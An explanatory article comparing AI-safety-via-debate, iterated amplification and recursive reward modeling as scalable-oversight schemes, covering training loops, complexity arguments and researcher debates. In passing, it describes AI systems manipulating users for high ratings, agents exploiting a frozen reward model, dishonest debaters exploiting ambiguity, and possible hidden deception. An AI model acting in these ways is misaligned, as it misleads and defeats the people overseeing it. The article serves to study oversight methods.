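# How AI safety via debate relates to iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling

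## The three schemes and how each one trains

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are three proposals for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge reliably without help, a problem known as scalable oversight. Researchers at OpenAI published debate in May 2018 and amplification in October, and a group based mostly at DeepMind published recursive reward modeling in November. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) still groups the three as approaches to scalable oversight. They remain largely research ideas, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such protocols in production.

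Debate's inventors described it as nearly equivalent to amplification, and the DeepMind group that proposed recursive reward modeling counted it as an instance of amplification. How accurate these descriptions are depends a good deal on how the schemes train, which differs more than the descriptions suggest.

### Where ordinary feedback runs out

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can compute it from the final score. For labelling images or driving well, a person has to supply it, usually in one of two ways. The person can provide correct answers, which the model learns to reproduce (supervised learning), or judge what the model does, and the model adjusts its behaviour to earn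 better judgments (reinforcement learning).

Training on human demonstrations or human judgments doesn't work if the person can't do the task and can't tell whether someone else has done it well. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale", and their main example is designing a public transit system. A planner's judgment of two competing designs may fall far short of the best possible judgment, and it takes about ten years to get new data on how a finished system performs. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) adds the example of managing every detail of a large computer network's security.

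Christiano and colleagues warn against getting around this problem by training on something measurable that usually goes along with the real goal. User satisfaction, for instance, may track long-term benefit to society fairly well until a system starts maximising it. The system may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

The problem has persisted as models have improved. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) observes that models now rival the best people at tasks whose results a program can check, but lag in creative writing and the design of scientific experiments. In those areas, developers still depend heavily on expensive expert labels or on ratings from other models, which can be unreliable and exploitable.

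In all three schemes, AI systems help the person who supplies the training signal. All three also rely on decomposition, which means splitting a hard question, or the evaluation of a hard task, into parts that are easier to answer or judge.

### Iterated amplification

Amplification starts from a person, H, and a model, X, that is at first useless. H may put questions to copies of X while working on a problem. The hope is that H with several copies of X will do at least slightly better than X alone, so that X always has something better than itself to learn from. The training loop of Christiano and colleagues runs as follows:

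1. H receives a question and asks X a subquestion whose answer would help. H does this a fixed number of times, then answers the original question. The system records every subquestion and answer.
2. A second model, H', learns from these records to predict H's decisions: what H would ask next, and what H would conclude from the replies.
3. H' takes over H's role. Together, H' and X answer many more questions, which produces a large set of question-and-answer pairs.
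4. X learns from these pairs, by supervised learning, to give the final answer directly.
5. The improved X answers the subquestions in the next round.

The fourth step is an example of distillation, which means training one fast model to reproduce the output of a slower composite system. Here the composite system is H' with its many calls to X. In the implementation, the four processes of recording, predicting, answering and learning run in parallel, and H' needs continual updating because the answers it gets from X keep changing.

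H' is meant to save human effort. It only has to learn how to split a question and combine the replies, which should take much less data than learning to solve the whole problem. In the experiments, amplification needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

One of the five toy tasks in those experiments shows how X builds up from easy questions to harder ones. X receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where a given item ends up after many shuffles. H can look up the effect of a single shuffle, so H can answer questions about two or three shuffles without X's help, and X soon learns those answers. H can then split a question about four shuffles into two questions about two shuffles for X to answer, with the second starting where the first left the item. Once X has learned to answer questions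 about four shuffles, it can help with eight. On each of the five tasks, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, using roughly twice the computation per question.

But the H in these experiments was a hand-written algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues said explicitly that their results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world problems. In their transit example, H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Each of those questions splits further, down to the average speed of the trains or the interest rate on the debt. H also has to decide how much each consideration matters. The way H combines the pieces defines a good answer, since there is no outside standard, and X is supposed to learn those value judgments along with the facts.

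The tree of subquestions is used only to produce training data. Once trained, X answers a question in one step and may well have found its own shortcuts. That is part of the appeal, because solving a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

Iterated amplification can also train the model X by reinforcement learning instead of supervised learning. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would do this, by learning a reward function from the combined system of the human H and X and then training X to maximise it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the version in which X simply learns to imitate the combined system "imitative amplification", and describes it as probably the most straightforward use of the framework.

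### Debate

In debate the person no longer has to think of the subquestions. Two AI agents argue, and the person decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define the basic game in this way:

1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
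4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to raise its own probability of winning.

The agents improve through self-play, in which copies of a model compete with each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi this way. Because both debaters can run on the same weights, neither should have a lasting advantage in ability, and the opponent gets stronger as the model improves. Speaking order could still give one side an advantage, so Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters make their statements simultaneously or playing each debate twice with the order reversed.

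"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the scheme with a question about where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent gives up because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

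The debaters leave out most of what could be said about the two destinations, such as their average temperatures or how their beaches compare. Each agent focuses on the point where the other's case looks weakest, so the judge sees one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. An agent that switches its answer partway through ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") should lose, because switching concedes that the opponent had a good reply to the original proposal. Debate therefore also decomposes the question, but the debaters choose how, and they follow only the branch they disagree about.

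Self-play requires more debates than humans can judge. Irving and colleagues therefore propose training a reward model, which learns from human feedback to score behaviour and whose scores are then used to train an agent. In debate, the reward model would learn to predict the human judge's verdicts and would decide most of the debates itself. They expect it to need less data than the debaters because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

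After training, the process can stop at the second step and use the answer alone, because the agent has learned to answer while expecting to face an opponent. The agents could still simulate a debate before answering to produce a stronger answer. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly, which might make debate uncompetitive with methods that use less computation but are less safe.

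The first debate experiment tested the game more than the training, since the debaters chose their moves by searching through possible continuations and did not learn. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and a judge that could see only six pixels of each. When the pixels were picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. Researchers have since used debate to train language models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the rewards come from a weaker language model that stays fixed while the debaters learn, which takes the original proposal's substitute for a human judge nearly to its limit.

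### Recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A user gives feedback on the outcomes an agent produces, a reward model learns from that feedback what the user wants, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to score well according to the reward model. The user doesn't need to know how to do the task or which of the agent's actions led to a good result.

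The reward model and the agent are trained at the same time, so the user has a chance to correct the reward model's mistakes as they appear. In earlier experiments with Atari games, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent learned to exploit the model's mistakes, so its score according to the reward model rose while its real score in the game plummeted.

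This basic version still requires a user who can tell a good outcome from a bad one. Leike and colleagues list several kinds of task where that fails, among them machine code, a folded protein, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects take time to show. Their solution is to apply the method repeatedly:

1. The user trains a first agent, A(1), by ordinary reward modeling on a task simple enough to judge alone.
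2. To train a more capable agent, A(k), the user examines its results with the help of the previous agent, A(k-1). The helper might summarise a large amount of material, supply background information or solve a subproblem that the user has carved off.
3. The user's feedback, now better informed, trains a reward model for A(k)'s task.
4. Reinforcement learning trains A(k) to earn high scores from that reward model.
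5. A(k) can then help the user evaluate A(k+1).

Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. To reward it properly, the user would have to read every novel in full and assess its quality, which is slow and expensive. So the user gets an assistant that summarises the plot, checks spelling and grammar, traces how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the assistant by reward modeling too. The user then scores each novel using the assistant's reports, and the scores help train the novel-writing agent.

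In recursive reward modeling, the assistant helps evaluate a novel that the agent has already written. The subquestions build up a judgment of the agent's work, whereas in amplification they build up an answer for the model to copy. The agent can therefore write the novel by whatever means it finds, without anyone showing it how to plot a book.

Splitting up an evaluation is risky because the user may forget to have some aspect of the novel checked, which leaves the agent free to do anything with it. Leike and colleagues say that the division has to be exhaustive, and they suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for what the proposal leaves out. They also think that in practice it might make more sense to train all the agents jointly than one after another, and that the agents could even be copies of a single model playing against each other,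 which somewhat resembles debate.

### The training differences side by side

The schemes also differ in how much behavior each piece of feedback covers. In amplification, X gets a target answer for every question, and each target is only one round of subquestions beyond what X can already do. A debater gets one verdict for a whole exchange and has to learn through repeated play which of its statements helped. In recursive reward modeling, the user likewise judges the outcome, and the agent learns through reinforcement learning which actions contributed to it, although users may also comment on the process. The table gives each scheme in its standard 2018 form, so it lists supervised learning for amplification, although Christiano and colleagues had a reinforcement learning version in mind for later.

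| | Iterated amplification | Debate | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets decomposed | The question | The dispute between two answers, along a single line of argument | The evaluation of an outcome |
| Who decomposes it | The person H, then the predictor H' | The two debaters | The user, possibly with help from earlier agents |
| How the main model learns | Supervised learning on the answers of H' and X together | Reinforcement learning through self-play | Reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores |
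| What the feedback covers | Each step: one question and its subquestions | The whole game | The outcome, with comments on the process optional |
| What the person does | Asks subquestions and combines the replies | Judges which debater won | Evaluates results with an assistant's help |

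## The view that debate and amplification are nearly equivalent

Debate and amplification train their models differently, but Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both papers, and Geoffrey Irving, debate's lead author, believed the two were nearly equivalent "in the sense that probably either they will both work or neither will". Christiano described this view in a November 2018 comment on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a forum post announcing recursive reward modeling. He didn't think they were the same algorithm, and he noted in the comment that debate doesn't obviously fit his definition of iterated amplification. But the two raise very similar research questions, which made him somewhat more optimistic that those questions were good ones to work on.

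Debate resembles amplification because Irving and colleagues found it while trying to understand amplification better. Their argument for near-equivalence begins with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

### Two routes to the same class of problems

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They also assume that the debaters have unlimited ability. Working alone, H can answer only the questions in the class P, which are those that a polynomial-time program can solve. If an AI may offer H a solution to check, H can also handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Letting an opponent object to the solution takes H further, and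 so does letting the AI answer the objection. With perfect play, Alice can win the debate over a statement q when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob says in x₁, she has a reply x₂, and so on until H accepts. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

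Recursion leads to the same complexity class as debate, PSPACE. Suppose a program splits a problem into subproblems and keeps splitting them to a polynomial depth. The number of subproblems may be exponential, but the program needs only polynomial memory because it can work through one branch at a time and store only that branch. Amplification is this kind of recursion, so Irving and colleagues expected amplification and debate to have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

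### Counting primes both ways

One of their examples is counting the primes up to some limit. For instance, there are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

In amplification, the person asks the model how many primes lie between 1 and 8 and how many between 9 and 16, then adds the answers, 4 and 2. Each range splits in half again, down to single numbers that the person can directly test for being prime. The full tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 questions. As in the shuffling task, the model learns the smallest cases first and builds up to the full range, so nobody has to look at the whole tree.

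Suppose Alice falsely claims in a debate that a range of numbers contains seven primes. She has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two counts have to add up to seven. Bob then picks the half whose count he says is wrong, and Alice has to split that half too.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits the range | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
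| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The judge has done four additions and checked one number.

Checking one path can be enough to judge the whole tree because two true counts can't add up to a false total. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her halves is also wrong, and the error can be traced down to a single number. If her total is right, she can give true counts all the way down, and no path Bob chooses will expose an error. But the path is only good evidence if Bob knows which half is wrong. If he chose at random in this example, he would reach the number 15 only one time in 16. With a range of 2⁵⁰ numbers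 and a single false entry, his chance would be one in 2⁵⁰. Researchers later found that in a long argument, even a capable debater can be unable to tell which part is wrong, a problem known as obfuscated arguments.

Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, described the relationship in similar terms in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. Amplification learns to imitate every part of the tree, while in debate one model can be thought of as representing the whole tree internally and the other as searching it for a faulty leaf. She added that debate takes fewer people to test in human experiments. Simulating a tree of 30 questions takes 30 people, because none of them should know the whole context, but a debate about the same tree takes only two debaters and a judge.

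The judge may need to read very little of a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge has to inspect. Suppose a circuit of m logic gates can carry out a computation. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her work or gives the location of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location Bob gives, Alice's output for that gate and the gate's two inputs, which is about log₂ m + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to every problem that debate can efficiently decide, and show that the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This saves the judge's time but not the debaters', because in the example Alice still has to write out a million values and Bob still has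 to find the bad one.

### Matching the parts of the two systems

Irving and colleagues also match the two schemes part by part. They divide amplification into an Answerer (the model being trained), a Questioner (which produces subquestions), and a Checker (which combines the replies into an answer). The Answerer corresponds to the debater who proposes an answer, the Questioner to the opposing debater, and the Checker to the judge.

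The Questioner fits the comparison with debate least well, because it imitates people's subquestions and doesn't compete to win. Irving and colleagues suggest training it to help the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's replies, which would give amplification a form of self-play. Training the debaters on statements written by people as well can make debate more like amplification. Irving and colleagues call the equivalence "far from exact", partly because the two schemes give feedback differently, but they argue that designers can adjust such features in either scheme.

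They similarly compare what each scheme assumes about people. Debate assumes that, with a human judge, telling a lie is harder than arguing against one. Standard amplification assumes that lying is harder than *questioning* a lie, when people do both the judging and the questioning. This overlap supports Christiano's prediction more directly than the complexity result does. If people can't reliably judge the small steps of an argument, both schemes are likely to fail, whatever class of problems they can solve in theory.

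The extra assumption about the questioner gives debate an advantage when there are many possible subquestions. In the vacation example, a debate can be settled in two statements if the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so Alice's only safe choice is the best destination. In amplification, a person who can compare only two destinations at a time has to run something like a knockout tournament, which for 1,024 destinations would make the tree ten levels deep.

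In a forum comment, Irving explained that a person may find it hard to think of the subquestion that would reveal a flaw. He also saw a possible advantage for amplification, because pure supervised learning seems less adversarial, but neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on that. He thought it was too early to distinguish the schemes in practice.

Debate's advantage disappears if amplification uses an adversarially trained Questioner. When the Answerer says "Alaska", this Questioner can immediately ask whether Bali would be better. But amplification then includes a model trained to find the most damaging question, which is most of what a debater does. Debate is therefore closer to this modified version than to the supervised version that Christiano and colleagues tested. The advantage also depends on the question. Counting primes up to 16 takes four levels of splitting in either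 scheme, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debating even a simple average over a large data set takes a logarithmic number of steps.

### A hybrid that can become either scheme

If the schemes are so close, it should be possible to build something in between. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed one such design in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020). In this design, the debaters are not copies of a model M but copies of the amplified model, meaning a person who can consult M. The training procedure runs roughly as follows:

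1. The system draws a question, and the amplified model gives an opening argument. To save human effort, M may sometimes argue alone.
2. After each argument, the amplified model decides whether the debate should continue. If it should, the other side argues next.
3. At the end, the amplified model decides whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful.
4. M receives a reward for arguments on the winning side and a penalty for signs of catastrophic behaviour. It also trains to reduce the difference between its own answers and those of the amplified model.

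The reward in the last step comes from debate, and the training on the amplified model's answers comes from amplification. Developers can gradually reduce the weight on either one to zero, which leaves only the other scheme. The length of the debates has a similar effect. If every debate stops after one argument, there is no contest and M just learns to imitate the amplified model, whereas longer debates bring the procedure closer to ordinary debate. Hubinger hoped the procedure would behave like amplification when amplification was giving good results and turn into debate when it wasn't.

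Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, doubted that the hybrid would keep debate's benefits. The argument for debate is that self-play moves toward an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, where honesty should be the best strategy. In the hybrid, M's advice passes through a person who isn't necessarily playing to win, which can change the equilibrium. Shah gave the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who dislikes paper and plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. To make that person play each move equally often, an adviser has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. The best advice therefore differs from the best play, so rewarding M for winning could conflict with training it to imitate what the person finally does.

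Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted the procedure to end up as amplification, so he was less worried about preserving the exact equilibrium of debate. He also expected M to become nearly identical to the amplified model in the limit, which would restore that equilibrium for anyone who tuned the procedure toward debate. His reply addresses the end of training, but Shah's doubt still applies to the mixed stages, when the two training signals could conflict.

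### How far the complexity argument holds

In July 2020, Hubinger also extended the complexity comparison to more schemes. He assumed a polynomial-time human and perfectly trained models, and asked which problems each scheme could be trusted to solve. His results for amplification concern HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", an idealised version in which a person can ask subquestions of further copies of the same arrangement. In weak HCH, the copies exchange ordinary text short enough for a person to read. In strong HCH, the text can also contain pointers to documents of any size. Each class in the table contains the ones above it.

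| Class | What it contains | Schemes shown to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time | Weak HCH, recursive reward modeling |
| NEXP | Problems where a "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | All problems that some program can always decide correctly | Strong HCH |

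These are lower bounds, so a scheme might reach further than the table shows, but plain debate can't. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why in *Writeup*, a report on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019. A program can search through every possible debate by backtracking, and it needs only enough memory for one transcript.

Amplification's apparent advantage over debate rests on the proof for EXP, which depends on recursion that Irving and colleagues had excluded. In the proof, a person is asked what a machine is doing at step *i* of a computation that runs for exponentially many steps. To answer, the person asks about step *i* − 1 and applies one simple rule. Each question is short, because even a huge step number has relatively few digits, but the chain of questions goes back to the first step. A computation of 2⁵⁰ steps would need a chain more than a quadrillion levels deep, and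 in training the model would have to learn the answer for each step before it could learn the next.

The gap in the table comes from allowing one scheme to go deeper than the other. Irving and colleagues compared debate with recursion of polynomial depth, and under that limit weak HCH reaches only PSPACE. A debate with exponentially many turns could follow the same chain as Hubinger's proof, with Bob choosing at each step which of Alice's claims about the previous step to dispute.

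Cross-examination shows how much a rule change can matter within debate. It lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since. Barnes and colleagues introduced it because dishonest debaters were exploiting ambiguous wording. In one of their examples, a debater falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". That range contains two primes only if it includes 5, which has already been counted in the range below. Otherwise it contains only 7. The debater wants to choose a meaning after seeing which part of the claim is attacked. The saved copy has to choose without knowing this, and the honest debater can then attack whichever part its answer makes false.

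The same mechanism raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP. A proof in NEXP may be far too long for the judge to read or the debate to contain, but the honest debater can ask saved copies about any part of it and show the judge any contradiction. This in effect commits the opponent to the whole proof from the start. Both debate and amplification reach higher classes in the table when their rules change, so the classes are better evidence about particular rules than about which scheme is stronger.

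### What real systems can learn

A commenter on Hubinger's results raised a broader objection to using these classes at all, arguing that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P on a useful scale. The schemes would solve such problems at their optimum, so no real system will reach that optimum. Arguments that the schemes are safe at the optimum therefore don't show that any system trained with them is safe.

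Hubinger accepted that such arguments don't automatically carry over to real models, and said a scheme would also need guarantees that hold away from the optimum. He regarded the complexity classes as something like analogies, useful for seeing how powerful a scheme is in principle. Irving and colleagues had also called their own complexity arguments "analogies only". In their view, the result shows that the judge's limited ability needn't be the bottleneck in theory, but not that people resemble the idealised judge. That judge is a polynomial-time program, which can do things no person can, such as multiply a trillion numbers together.

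Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, go further and argue that learning should be central to the study of scalable oversight, since a winning strategy may exist that the debaters cannot find. They also doubt that AI systems will surpass people mainly by solving the hardest cases of computationally difficult problems. A system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, more likely succeeds because it has learned regularities in the proteins found in nature.

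Lechner and colleagues model debaters who don't know the judge's rule in advance. The debaters learn about it from one verdict per debate and never see the correct answer. In one constructed case, the judge reliably accepts the right answer only if the debater picks a particular argument, which varies unpredictably from question to question. Opposing debaters who each follow a best strategy can propose the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the right answers make at most one mistake. The example is artificial, but it shows that competition, which the original argument relies on to produce honesty, can hinder learning.

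The judge's mistakes can also multiply the debaters' mistakes in this model. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct label after each prediction, *k* corrupted labels add roughly *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. Lechner and colleagues find cases of debate where, if the judge makes *k* mistakes, the number the debaters make grows in proportion to *k* × *d*, where *d* is the number they would make with a perfect judge.

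The model covers debate only. Standard amplification supplies target answers, so the system being trained doesn't have to discover a winning argument by trial and error, although it will copy any mistakes in those targets. Two schemes can therefore solve the same class of problems under perfect play and still differ in how easily a real system learns to solve them. This means the complexity result only weakly supports the prediction that debate and amplification will either both work or both fail.

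## The view that all three belong to one family

When DeepMind announced recursive reward modeling in November 2018, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked whether it was new. In a comment on Vika's post, he pointed out that Christiano had already suggested recursive reward modeling as one version of his own approach. Dai was glad that Christiano's agenda might get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind apparently had no approach that was more promising, or at least "uncorrelated" with Christiano's. Dai's concern makes sense because two versions of one idea may well fail for the same reasons.

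Jan Leike, lead author of the recursive reward modeling paper, replied that he wasn't entirely sure. While developing the scheme, his group had thought of amplification as something quite different, a way to imitate how experts reason. He now understood it as a broad framework for training machine-learning systems with a person in the loop. He wrote that on this reading "it's not obvious to me what isn't" amplification, and that debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, all seemed to be instances of it.

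### What counts as amplification

Christiano answered by defining iterated amplification as a combination of two steps. Amplification makes an agent more capable, and distillation uses a strong expert to train a fast agent. The output of each step becomes the input of the other. Amplification usually means splitting a task into pieces and using the agent for each one, but Christiano allowed for other methods and didn't consider the human essential.

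| System | What makes the agent more capable | How the next agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification as tested in 2018 | H splits a question among copies of X | X learns to reproduce the combined answers |
| AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo | A search tries out many moves, guided by the network | The network learns to predict the search's choices and the winner |
| Recursive reward modeling | The user evaluates outcomes with help from A(k-1) | A(k) learns from a reward model trained on the user's feedback |
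| Debate | No separate step | Two copies learn from the judge's verdict on their game |

Recursive reward modeling fits the family because each trained agent strengthens the evaluator used to train the next one. Christiano said that debate doesn't seem to fit at first glance, although he thought it would probably succeed or fail together with amplification. Debate's training has no stage that first builds a stronger system and then trains a fast model on that system's output.

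The boundary with debate is not sharp, though. As debaters improve, the judge hears better objections and can give better verdicts, which train better debaters. If recursive reward modeling trains all its agents jointly, as Leike and colleagues thought might be sensible in practice, it loses the clear sequence of stages that distinguishes it from debate.

A better reason to group recursive reward modeling with amplification is that both rely on the same kind of safety argument. Christiano hoped that the agent would stay aligned if each amplification and distillation step preserved alignment, and if amplification always produced an expert smart enough to train the agent. Leike and colleagues compare their version to a proof by induction, in which the whole series of agents is aligned if the first one is and each helps train another aligned agent. They leave open whether small mistakes by one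 agent cause larger ones in the next, which would break the argument. Debate relies instead on honesty being the best strategy within a single game.

Calling recursive reward modeling an instance of amplification describes its structure and doesn't imply that it was derived from amplification. Christiano believed the DeepMind group had arrived at it mostly independently. He had introduced the framework as a tool for analysis and hoped it wouldn't reduce the credit others got for ideas that happened to fit it.

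### Evaluating outcomes and imitating experts

Leike and colleagues first took amplification to be a method they call "imitating expert reasoning." Their example is working out how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combine the answers into an estimate. A model learns to reason the same way, and developers can then run many copies in parallel or distill the model into a faster one.

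Recursive reward modeling doesn't need an expert to show how to make the estimate. An agent could submit a figure with an explanation, and a helper could check the population number or point out that the explanation ignores canned fruit. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, but they acknowledge that this can fail when the outcome is very simple, such as a yes or no. Checking a bare "yes" may be as hard as answering the question, so it helps to have an explanation, which is usually easier to judge than to produce.

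They expected imitation of expert reasoning to produce agents that are easier to interpret and trust. But they suspected that it might not be economically competitive, depending on how good the expert's reasoning is and how much easier evaluation is for the task. Both methods count as amplification under Christiano's definition, so the label doesn't distinguish copying a trusted way of thinking from rewarding whatever way of thinking produces good results.

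### A plan and its worst flaw

The same forum thread shows how similar recursive reward modeling can be to debate. A commenter asked how splitting 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into two smaller sums could resemble the logical formulas in the paper. Leike replied that this was an example of imitating expert reasoning. In recursive reward modeling, one agent proposes a plan, another names its largest weakness, and the user judges how serious that weakness is.

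In the paper's numbering, A(2) proposes the plan, x, and A(1) responds with the flaw, y. (Leike's comment numbers the agents the other way round.) Suppose for simplicity that the user gives only a pass or a fail, and write φ(x, y) = 1 if plan x passes after the user has considered flaw y. A(2) can be sure of passing when

∃x ∀y φ(x, y) = 1.

In words, there is a plan that passes whatever flaw A(1) names. Suppose the task is to deliver vaccines to a remote clinic, and A(2) has three possible plans:

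| Plan | Flaw: the road may flood | Flaw: it costs too much | Flaw: the vaccines may get warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Plane | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Refrigerated boat | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A user who thinks only about temperature would approve all three plans. With A(1)'s help, the user learns about the flooding if A(2) proposes the truck and about the cost if A(2) proposes the plane. A(2)'s best choice is therefore the boat, the only plan that survives every objection.

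A debate that stops after two statements has the same form, with Alice proposing a plan and Bob objecting. If A(1) claimed the harbour was closed but the user couldn't check this, the user would need more help. With a third agent, A(3) would propose the plan, A(2) would name the flaw and A(1) would help the user assess it. This is much like Alice answering Bob in a longer debate. Each extra level adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. Christiano called this analogy loose, because trained agents wouldn't really find the best response at each level.

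Leike accepted the similarity but noted that in recursive reward modeling, judgments don't have to be pass or fail, outcomes aren't limited to text, and the human is more closely involved. The last difference is a matter of degree, since both schemes use a reward model in place of the human during much of training.

The two schemes can also reward the critic differently. In a zero-sum game, A(1) wins only if the plan fails, so when A(2) proposes the boat, A(1) has a reason to exaggerate its flaws. But the paper has the user evaluate A(1)'s assistance separately from the plan, so the user could reward A(1) for accurately reporting that the boat has no serious flaws. Recursive reward modeling comes closest to debate when the helper's job is to attack the work, but helpers can have other jobs. The assistant that summarises a novel's plot, for example, doesn't have to oppose the author.

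### Hubinger's 11 proposals

In 2020 Hubinger put the schemes into a wider comparison, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He assessed each proposal on four criteria:

- **Outer alignment:** whether a model that really pursued its training objective would do what people want.
- **Inner alignment:** whether training produces a model that really pursues that objective.
- **Training competitiveness:** whether a leading developer could afford the method without losing its lead.
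- **Performance competitiveness:** whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

Six of the 11 proposals Hubinger reviews are forms of amplification, including recursive reward modeling, which he describes as amplification with reward modeling as the distillation step. He redraws DeepMind's diagram in amplification's terms to show that the two procedures match. They match exactly only if every agent is the same model at a different stage of training, and he notes that recursive reward modeling can also use separate models. He gives debate its own entry and describes it as self-play on a zero-sum game.

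His assessments show how much schemes within the amplification family can differ. If a model learns purely by imitation, its ideal endpoint is HCH, a tree made up only of people consulting one another. The corresponding tree for recursive reward modeling also contains models trained to maximise learned rewards, so its behaviour is harder to predict. It might perform better by finding ideas that no person would think of and carrying out long-term strategies, but its agents might also compete for control over the final output.

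In some ways recursive reward modeling is closer to debate than to imitation. Both learn from judgments and don't need demonstrations of the reasoning, and both can reward a model for what happens later in an episode. Hubinger thought that rewarding later events could make deception harder to rule out. As a safeguard for amplification, he considered verifying that the model chooses each output by a fixed standard, without regard to later consequences, but this may not work for a model whose reward depends on those consequences. In debate, the second debater may also have to argue for an answer it doesn't believe, and any test for deception has to allow for this.

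### How scalable oversight became the shared label

The schemes now usually appear together under "scalable oversight", but the term originally meant something narrower. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced it with a robot that cleans an office. The real goal might be for the user to be as happy as possible after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. A quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, can lead the robot to sweep the mess under the rug.

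The user in this example could judge the office well with enough time. Most of the proposed solutions were therefore ways to learn more from a limited number of judgments, such as training an agent that sees its reward in only 10% of episodes. Another proposal, hierarchical reinforcement learning, looks more like the later schemes because a top-level agent delegates work to subagents and rewards them for completing it.

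In 2018, Leike and colleagues still used "scalable oversight" in the narrower sense, for the problem of training an agent with sparse human feedback. They considered this a narrower version of the problem they wanted to solve. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) covers both meanings. It begins with designers' limited time for monitoring, then argues that with sufficiently intelligent systems the issue becomes safety, because people may no longer be able to tell whether a system is deceiving them.

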